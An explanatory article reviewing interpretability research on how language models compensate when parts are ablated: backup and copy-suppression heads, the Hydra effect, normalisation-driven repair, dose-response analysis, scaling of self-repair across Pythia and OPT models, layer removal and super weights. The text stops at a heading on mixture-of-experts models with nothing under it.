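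Language models resemble organisms more than other machines in how their parts get their functions. Whitacre, following Edelman and Gally, observes that engineers usually give each component one job and remove unnecessary interactions, which makes cause and effect easier to follow. A language model's heads and neurons instead acquire their functions together during training, and nothing prevents those functions from overlapping.

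The biggest difference between cells and language models is how they recover. Cells can switch genes on or off over hours, and yeast populations can evolve over generations. A language model's weights are fixed during a run, so any compensation has to come from existing components responding to altered inputs. The zebrafish and the evolving yeast are better comparisons for a model that developers train further after damaging it. The best comparison for ablation is deleting a yeast gene whose duplicate was already active.

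Chains of compensation would also be more limited than in the restaurant, where any worker could help any other. Within a single forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a head can respond only to the loss of heads in earlier layers, and no layer can repair damage to the last one. The extra layers in a larger model allow longer chains, though not necessarily helpful ones.

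### Degenerate knowledge neurons

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applies the biological idea directly to language models. Earlier work had described "knowledge neurons", which are neurons in a model's MLP layers that strongly affect whether it recalls a particular fact. Chen and colleagues found that different neurons could store the same fact, and called these degenerate knowledge neurons. Suppressing some of them left the fact largely intact, while suppressing all of them together did much more damage. The researchers argued that this overlap makes a model's factual knowledge more robust, and they used the neurons to help models detect false statements.

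The experiment is a reasonable test of overlap because it compares removing the parts separately with removing them together. It is less conclusive about the kind of overlap. Identical copies would give the same result, so showing degeneracy would also require finding conditions in which the neurons do different things. It is also hard to tell whether the remaining neurons had stored the fact all along or later layers changed their output in response to the suppression.

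### Another meaning of degeneracy

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, uses "degeneracy" for something else. There, a model is degenerate if many different settings of its parameters give the same function. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a and b, and the correct output is 6 times the input x:

output = a × b × x

Any a and b whose product is 6 will work, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. The theory measures this freedom by asking what volume of parameter settings has an error below some small threshold ε. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the volume shrinks in proportion to

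ε^λ

where λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more degeneracy. If only one setting of the two parameters worked, λ would normally be 1. Here it is ½, because changes along the curve a × b = 6 cost nothing.

This kind of degeneracy concerns alternative versions of a whole network, while the biological kind concerns parts that coexist in one network. The lobster simulations are closer to the mathematical sense, since they compared millions of separate circuits. The two can easily come apart. Consider a second model:

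output = (a + b) × x

The second model, which adds a and b, has the same learning coefficient as the first, ½, because any a and b that add up to 6 will work. But the two models respond differently to damage. Setting a to zero in the first model makes the output zero, whatever b is. In the second model, with a and b both equal to 3, the same change halves the output.

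## How a language model compensates for a removed part

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair by accident. They had found three heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about Mary and John. Other heads in the circuit came in several copies, so the team removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. To their surprise, the model could still do the task, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%.

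Later studies found similar behaviour in larger models and on ordinary text. Researchers still disagree about what causes it, and one of these studies argues that nothing in the model switches on when a part is missing.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

After removing the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues measured every remaining head's direct effect again. Some heads that had contributed little before were now the main sources of the right answer. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name mover heads.

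The eight heads behaved differently in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John", the wrong answer. In biological terms, this is closer to degeneracy than to redundancy, because the heads normally did different things but could do the same job after part of the model was removed.

Two other heads also changed, 10.7 and 11.10, which are named for their layer and their position in it, counting from zero. In the intact model they attend to "Mary" and lower its score, so Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers. After the removal, 11.10 lowered it less and 10.7 raised it. The model therefore kept its answer partly because some heads added more to the right name's score and others subtracted less.

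### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had studied only one task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole attention layer at a time by resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts from the same set. Then they compared each later layer's direct effect with its value in the intact model.

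In examples from McGrath and colleagues, removing an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit the name isn't quite accurate, since the model usually recovers only part of what it lost.

The MLP layers responded differently. Late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of whichever token the model was about to predict, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that token was missing. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of how it creates self-repair. Suppose one component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net increase of 0.3. If researchers remove the first component, the later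 one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The network seems to have made up for 0.7 of the loss, but no other part has started doing what the removed component did.

When an early layer was removed, other attention layers did much of the compensating, but when layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the compensation came from reduced erasure. For that layer, a straight line relating its direct effect to the size of the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Around the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

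These figures cover only what the missing layer contributed directly to the final score. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether attention layer 20 also replaced information that the missing layer would have passed to other layers.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. They found that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and":

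1. Earlier layers predict that the next word will be "love", which has just appeared.
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" in the text.
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall and colleagues drew part of their evidence directly from the weights. They calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, it was the same token. They also calculated how attending to a token changes the scores. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most.

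They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model. The comparison was with deleting the head's whole direct effect:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left) / (shift with nothing left)

The result was 76.9%, an unusually complete account of one component's role.

Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 has a weaker effect in the Mary and John sentence when the name movers are removed. The name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 suppresses that prediction. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed name movers and measured each later head's share of the total rise in contributions. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

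The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to "Mary" when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are missing. Since they raise the score of a name they attend to, this also restores the answer. It is less clear what they detect. McDougall and colleagues edited the signal that reached the backup heads, removing the residual stream direction that stands for "Mary" as the next word. Most of the heads behaved much as before, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

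Self-repair can also compensate for the removal of a head that suppresses tokens. Head 11.10 suppresses a token less when head 10.7 has already suppressed it. If researchers remove 10.7, then 11.10 suppresses the token more, so the ablation makes 10.7 look less important than it is.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair occurs beyond a few specific tasks. They removed attention heads one at a time from Pythia-1B while it processed a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because a head usually matters for only a few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

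Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. On average it was incomplete, so the correct token's score still fell when a head was removed, but the amount of repair varied widely. For the same head, the network might make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on the next. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule.

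Rushing and Nanda traced part of this compensation to individual neurons. When they removed a particular late head from Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In the smaller models they examined, the neurons that compensated most usually lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same kind of erasure in whole layers.

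The neurons that compensated changed from prompt to prompt. For one removed head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a layer also shifted by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so a few strong neurons account for only part of the compensation.

### How normalisation restores a score

Rushing and Nanda noticed that some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair. This was odd because the Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after a head in the last layer. The only step left before the model computes the logits is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length.

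Let r be the final residual stream, u the direction for the correct token, and S the number that the model divides by. Then

logit = (r·u) / S

Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream from r to r + h and the divisor from S to S′. The new logit is

new logit = (r·u + h·u) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

where the change in direct effect, h·u/S, uses the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

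change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Taking away the change in direct effect leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

If S and S′ are equal, there is no self-repair. If S′ is smaller, the model divides what remains by a smaller number, which amplifies it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has offset 38% of the loss. If the ratio were above about 1.053, the logit would be higher than before the ablation.

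The amplification applies to every token, but it still affects the probabilities because it widens the gaps between logits, for example from 10 to 10.2.

S′ tends to be smaller than S because a head that strongly supports the right token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda checked this with a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the last layer of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it.

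To estimate how much normalisation contributes overall, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair it caused on each token by the head's direct effect on that token. They counted negative results as 0% and results above 100% as 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers. They describe this as possibly 30% of self-repair, though it is a share of the head's direct effect. They also warn that the capping makes the average hard to interpret, because it could partly reflect normalisation making up more than the entire loss on about 30% of tokens and little on the others.

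### Does anything switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the components that compensate for an ablation already respond to the signal in the intact model, and that the ablation only changes how much of the signal they receive. This challenges the idea, suggested by words such as "backup" and "self-repair", that a part is idle until another part fails.

An ordinary ablation compares a model only with and without a component. It can't distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that was already reducing its output in proportion to a signal, because both could show the same change. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the signal gradually.

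The study used a true-or-false task in which each true statement had a false twin, identical except for the fact it asserted. In each of four models, the researchers found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the answer. When they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the twin statement, the models' overall preference for the right answer shrank by 53% to 57%.

They then set the core neurons to values in between. For a core neuron, let a be its normal activation on a statement and m the midpoint between that and its activation on the twin. If researchers set the neuron to v, the dose is

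λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 2. A dose of +1 leaves both activations unchanged. A dose of 0 sets both to 2, so the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. A dose of −1 swaps the activations, so the neuron carries the signal for the opposite answer.

| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false twin |
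|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

In this example, zero ablation more than reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, even though it seems like a neutral way to remove the signal. Mean ablation is better on average, but it can still land far from the midpoint for a particular pair. In GPT-2 Small, mean-ablating name mover head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of sentence pairs. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other text the researcher draws. This could explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda found, although the study didn't repeat their experiment.

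At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer, written E. They replaced the component's activation with its activation on the twin, where they had set the core to the same dose, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. E is negative if the component opposes the right answer. The results were close to a straight line:

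E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. The study calls a component a relay if it passes the signal on (positive γ) and a counterweight if it works against the signal (negative γ).

One counterweight, a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, has an own value of about −0.39 and a γ of about −0.40. On the line, its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral and roughly zero when the core's signal is reversed. The neuron therefore opposes the answer in the intact model and opposes it less when the core is neutral. A researcher who compared only these two cases would see its contribution rise by 0.40 after the ablation and might mistake it for a backup.

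The researchers tested 81 neurons and other directions that came after the core and wrote words related to truth or falsehood. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays, though a different selection of components could give a different ratio. Of the remaining 13 directions, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

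To check the shape, they fitted each line using doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²), depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for an exact straight line, since a slightly curved one predicted the same results considerably better. The line also holds only for |λ| ≤ 1, the range between a neuron's normal values on the two statements. With larger doses, the response levels off.

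The researchers also returned to the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, for which others had already identified the circuit of heads. They varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten heads in later layers that belong to that circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. The strongest was copy suppression head 10.7, with a γ of −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest.

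Of the remaining three heads, two showed no measurable response, and head 11.10's response was curved. When the researchers also controlled head 10.7, the curve straightened. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that 11.10 responds to what 10.7 does.

A backup head can be a counterweight and still raise the correct name's score. If its own value is +0.3 and its γ is −0.1, it adds 0.2 in the intact model and 0.3 when the name movers' signal is neutral. It adds less when the name movers already support the answer, which matches how backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers are copying.

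The study makes a strong case that much of what looks like repair is a gradual response already present in the intact model. Its claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair goes further than the evidence. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, the study covers one task with a one-word answer, and Rushing and Nanda found the most irregular behaviour on ordinary text. It also doesn't rule out that some components are inactive in the intact model and switch on after an ablation. The four main models come from different families and all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test whether counterweights become stronger with scale.

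### Two estimates for normalisation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked to the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's figure is around 30%, but it measures something different.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much normalisation changes the correct token's whole logit, as a share of the removed head's direct effect. The newer study measured how much it changes one neuron's contribution, as a share of the total change in that contribution. If normalisation scales everything up by 2%, a logit of 10 gains 0.2, but a contribution of −0.8 changes by only 0.016. Normalisation can therefore restore much of a lost score while accounting for almost none of the change in a particular neuron's contribution.

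The interventions also differ, so both estimates could be right. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector. Giving a neuron its value from the opposite statement replaces one signal with another, and a large enough dose can lengthen the vector. The 4.5% figure comes from the strongest dose, well outside the range where the law holds. Within that range, the figure never exceeded 0.6%. These checks covered one neuron in each of three models, and the researchers accept that the checks don't apply to ordinary ablation.

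### Why models compensate at all

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes compensation, since a model trained with it has to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues' results show that compensation can occur without dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But Pythia models also use separate matrices to read in tokens and to score them at the end, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so dropout may not explain the difference.

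McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favor networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout".

Counterweights may also be useful in the intact model, with self-repair as a side effect. Training penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong. Suppose a model raises the probability of its most likely token from 98% to 99%, halving the probability of every other token. The penalty falls by about 0.01 if that token is correct and rises by about 0.69 if it is not. Unless the model is right almost every time, a counterweight that limits its confidence will lower its average penalty.

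There is some evidence that copy suppression reduces a model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7, which suppresses copying, makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. They caution that this effect could be incidental, and that such heads might form simply to correct earlier heads that copy too much.

The components that compensate for a removed part seem to form before developers train a model to follow instructions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found the same components responding in the pretrained versions of all four models. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, they restored a larger share of the lost signal before instruction training than after it. In Qwen, the share fell from 22–27% to 9–10%.

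If some components usefully limit the model's confidence, that explains why they would do so less after an ablation, but not why others, such as the backup name movers, would add more to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis as an explanation. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job. The earliest one usually does it and leaves a signal in the stream that the job is done, so later heads do less. If researchers remove the earliest head, that signal is missing and a later head does the job.

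Two of their observations support this. The backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text even when no part of the model has been removed. And when Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, those heads began to copy names.

They also found heads that respond to their own output. They took the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium, added it to the stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. The more of its output they added, the less the head contributed. One would expect this if the head's output signals that the correction is complete. It also fits the gradual response in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, since a head that corrects the remaining error should contribute more when more error remains.

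Iterative inference doesn't describe everything a model does. Rushing and Nanda noticed no self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token, or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They suggest these jobs may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them. Other jobs, such as dealing with the repeated name in the Mary and John sentence, may need too many steps for several heads to be able to do them.

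## Whether compensation grows with model size

Gupta and colleagues found that larger models made up for less of the damage when they lost a part, at least on the sentence about Mary and John. The researchers removed a similar amount of support for the right name from six Pythia models. The three smallest models recovered all of it, and the two largest recovered about a third. The argument that larger models are harder to control depends on the opposite pattern, in which bigger networks make up for more of the damage.

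Other experiments seem to contradict this, since larger models often lose less performance than smaller ones when whole layers are removed. But most of those experiments measure only how well the model performs after the removal. A model can perform well without a part because the other parts compensate for its absence, or because the part contributed little in the first place.

### Matching the damage

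Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads, which, like the name movers in GPT-2 Small, attend to "Mary" and raise its score. The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. The share of a loss that a network repairs may depend on the size of the loss. For example, a copy suppression head that lowers the answer's score by 0.2 logits can, by stopping, offset all of a 0.2-logit loss but only a tenth of a 2-logit loss.

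To match the damage across models, they ranked the retrieval heads in each model by direct effect and set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero until the total loss in logits was close to a target. If zeroing a whole head would have overshot the target, they reduced its output instead. They chose these settings on 1,000 sentences and applied them unchanged to 2,000 new ones, where the models lost between 0.76 and 0.89 logits, roughly a fifth of the intact models' preference for "Mary" over "John".

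### Where the lost score goes

The score here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Gupta and colleagues split the effect of the damage on this score as follows:

H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make.
- H, the harm, is how far the score actually falls.
- R, the release, is how much less the copy suppression heads, which act as counterweights, lower the score.
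- B, the backup response, is the change in the direct contributions of all the other heads and MLP layers, added together.
- N is the effect of the final normalisation.

The equation holds by definition, because R, B and N cover everything that can change apart from the removed heads. The experiment measures each term. If nothing responded to the damage, H would equal D, so D − H is the total repair. This is the subtraction Rushing and Nanda use to define self-repair, applied to a group of heads and to the gap between two names.

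In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the deficit was 0.797 logits:

H = 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067

The harm is negative, so the damaged model preferred "Mary" slightly more than the intact one did. The network repaired 0.864 logits, or 108% of the deficit. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the deficit was 0.851 logits:

H = 0.851 − 0.076 − 0.144 − 0.049 ≈ 0.58

Here the network repaired only 32%. The table gives the results for all six models, with B split into attention heads and MLP layers.

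| Parameters | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation (N) | Harm (H) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
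| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The share doesn't decline steadily. It is highest at 1 billion parameters, drops from 104% to 46% between 1.4 and 2.8 billion, and is the same in the two largest models. The 1.4-billion-parameter model lost slightly less than the researchers intended, but the difference is too small to explain the drop.

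The contrast between the smallest and largest models doesn't depend on the exact amount of damage. Gupta and colleagues estimated by interpolation that, at a deficit of 0.5 logits, the smallest model repaired about 110% of the damage and the largest about 24%. When ten heads were removed from each model, without matching the damage, the figures were about 80% and 29%.

### Why larger models repair less

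One reason is that larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy suppression heads lower the score by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, or 5%. When the researchers removed retrieval heads, the release of suppression made up for 73% of the deficit in the smaller model and 9% in the larger one.

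Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that larger models suppress the answer less because they get closer to the right value without suppression, while small models overshoot and need it to correct the error. They applied each model's final scoring step to the residual stream after every layer to see how the prediction developed. In the four smaller models, the preference for "Mary" rose above its final value partway through the network and then came back down, but in the two largest it was highest at the end.

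The evidence for this is suggestive. In four models the researchers examined at several stages of training, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. The overshoot also disappears if "Mary" is scored against the average of all other tokens instead of against "John".

Release can't explain the sudden drop after 1.4 billion parameters, because it was close to zero in the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models and slightly higher in the next one. The drop came from the other attention heads, whose net response fell from 0.754 logits to 0.093. The deficit remaining after release was similar in all the models from 1 billion parameters up, so the heads' weaker response wasn't due to having less to repair.

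The six models seem to fall into three groups. The smallest relies mostly on release, the next two rely almost entirely on other attention heads, and the three largest get only a little compensation from each source.

### More heads respond, but they restore less

The other heads can still be responding when the net response is small. B is a sum, so increases in some heads can cancel decreases in others. Gupta and colleagues found that the smallest set of heads accounting for 90% of the increases contained one head in the 1-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

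They then removed the retrieval heads again while holding this set at its normal output, so that it couldn't respond. In the largest model, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits, from 0.581 to 0.878, so these heads had clearly been limiting the harm. The increase is slightly more than the deficit, even though the net response of the attention heads had been only 0.071. The researchers suggest that opposing changes elsewhere might cancel much of this set's effect, but haven't tested this. The two figures also needn't match, because holding a head fixed changes what later layers receive.

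| Parameters | Heads in the responding set | Extra harm when they can't respond |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.145 |
| 1B | 1 | 0.101 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.381 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.840 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.114 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.297 |

By this measure, compensation doesn't decline with size. The protective effect was largest in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which repaired less than half of its deficit overall. The number of responding heads tends to rise with size, as does the number of retrieval heads, which goes from 98 in the smallest model to 389 in the largest. Larger models may therefore have more parts that can do the same job, but on this task the extra parts don't seem to lead to more repair, as some people expect they would.

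The 1-billion-parameter model shows that blocking only one kind of response can be misleading. Holding its single backup head fixed added 0.10 logits of harm. Holding the copy suppression heads fixed as well turned a small gain into a loss of 0.815 logits, about the size of the whole deficit. Each mechanism can probably compensate for the other. If the backup head can't restore the prediction of "Mary", the copy suppression heads have less to suppress, so their suppression drops further.

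### Other models and other kinds of damage

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on OPT, a family of models from Meta. As the models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, release offset less of a 0.5-logit deficit. In the largest model, it offset none, and the copy suppression heads did slightly more harm than before. This supports the first explanation in a second model family, but the repeated comparison didn't include the backup response.

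The researchers also tested a more practical kind of damage, quantisation, which means storing weights at lower precision. Developers often do this to make a model cheaper to run. The researchers rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits and measured how much of the lost contribution reached the output.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 55% (410M) | 91% (12B) |
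| OPT | 41% (125M) | 98% (6.7B) |

The trend is in the same direction as before, although the Pythia models in between varied and two of them never lost as much as the researchers intended. The smallest Pythia model repaired 45% of the loss here, compared with more than 100% when the researchers removed heads. As with the zebrafish, the response seems to depend on the kind of damage as well as the amount.

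A third test removed half of all the attention heads other than the copy suppression heads. When the selection included many of the strongest retrieval heads, repair fell with model size but stayed positive. When the selection was random and included fewer of them, repair showed no clear trend. This test is less direct because removing so many heads also removes some that might have compensated.

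The main limitation is that these results come from one task, with sentences built from 30 templates. The comparison also has only one trained model of each size. The error bars show variation between sentences, but they can't show whether a second 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained from a different starting point, would also repair less than half. And because the researchers used zero ablation, two models could lose the same direct contribution and still receive different doses, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses the term.

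Rushing and Nanda tested models of several sizes on ordinary text, but their results don't settle whether compensation grows with model size. They plotted the repair in logits without matching the damage across models, so a model could show more repair simply because its heads contributed more. They also warn that dividing the repair by the direct effect on each token often gives extreme values. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by dividing the average repair by the average deficit. A matched comparison like theirs on ordinary text would be a much better test of whether the trend is general.

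### Losing whole layers

A network has spare capacity if it can lose some of its parts and still do its job. It compensates if the remaining parts change what they do because of the loss. In the equation above, the harm can be small because the deficit is small or because the repair is large. Measuring only the harm can't show which is the case.

Most research on removing layers has this limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted the layers of a language model one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely affected the model's predictions. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

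*PIP* (2025) presents a method for choosing which layers to remove and allows a comparison within the OPT family. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

| Parameters | Intact | About 12% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| 2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| 6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

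With about 30% of layers removed, perplexity rose to 5.8 times its original value in the smallest model and 2.7 times in the largest. In the same model family, Gupta and colleagues found that larger models released less suppression. Both results can be true, because a larger model could have more layers it can do without and still respond less when it loses a part it was using.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a possible reason why deep models can do without some of their layers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, skipping a layer in the second half of the network could change the prediction of the next token considerably but had little effect on predictions for later tokens. The study concludes that these layers work mostly independently, each refining the current prediction. If so, removing one would eliminate that layer's refinement but change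 little in what the others do.

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) provides a more direct test. Removing two nearby layers together often does more harm than would be expected from removing each separately, as would happen if each layer normally compensated for the other. But the extra harm correlated only weakly with how much of a removed layer's contribution the later layers restored (rank correlation 0.17), and much more strongly with the distance between the two layers (0.72). In two of four models, the extra harm was also greater when nearby layers computed similar things. The other two, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, showed no clear link.

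Extra damage from removing parts together is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of compensation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used a similar signal to find backup heads, but also held those heads fixed and confirmed that this made the damage worse.

### Spare capacity in wide networks

Networks can also grow by becoming wider, with more neurons in each layer. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) studied what the extra width adds. They trained "student" networks of different widths to copy the outputs of a small "teacher" network. Because they knew the teacher's width, they could tell when a student had more neurons than the task required.

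They then measured how much of each student's training it actually needed. A direction here is a combination of changes to many parameters at once. Matveev and colleagues ranked the directions by how strongly they affected the student's output, kept the first k and reset the rest. Their measure is

recovery rank = the smallest k for which the error stays below a chosen threshold

While a student was narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron added 21 parameters and raised the recovery rank by about 10.8. Once the student was wider than the teacher, each extra neuron raised the rank by only 1.7, so most of the added parameters were spare.

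The researchers had difficulty finding this spare capacity by removing individual parts. When they deleted weights or whole neurons, the number of parameters they had to keep still grew with width. The unused directions seem to be spread across the network rather than concentrated in idle neurons that could serve as backups. This is closer to the mathematical meaning of degeneracy than to the biological one.

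The result also depends on the task. When the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, the recovery rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. These networks are tiny, and it is unclear which case a language model resembles, since predicting text may be so hard that extra capacity is always useful. The recovery rank also doesn't measure compensation, because it doesn't track how the rest of the network responds when a part is lost.

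### Single weights that a model can't do without

Larger models may have more spare capacity overall but still depend heavily on a few parts. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting one particular weight to zero in the 7-billion-parameter Llama made it produce gibberish, and compared this with removing 7,000 other unusually large weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
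|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

A super weight sits in an early MLP layer and produces one very large activation, which stays in the residual stream through all the later layers. Removing the weight shifts the model's predictions towards common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9%. Restoring the activation by hand recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy.

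The damage occurs early enough for almost the whole network to respond, but the model still fails. Later layers probably depend on the enormous activation, so they work less well without it, which Rushing and Nanda would call breakage.

Larger models have super weights too, but the number shows no clear trend with size. Yu and colleagues found one in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, two in the 13-billion version and three in the 30-billion version, but only one in each of the two sizes of Llama 2 they checked, and six in the much smaller Phi-3-mini.

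In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed two super weights from each of two OLMo models. Perplexity rose to about 3,700 times its original value in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 4,400 times in the 7-billion-parameter model. On a multiple-choice science test, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to chance, while the larger model's fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The larger model was therefore more robust in test accuracy but not in perplexity. The test only requires a model to rank four given answers, so a model can do well on it even when it can no longer write coherent text.

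The same researchers saw no effect in five other models, including Gemma-2-9B. In those models, they chose which weights to remove by size instead of looking for the enormous activations, so they may have removed the wrong ones.

### Mixture-of-experts models

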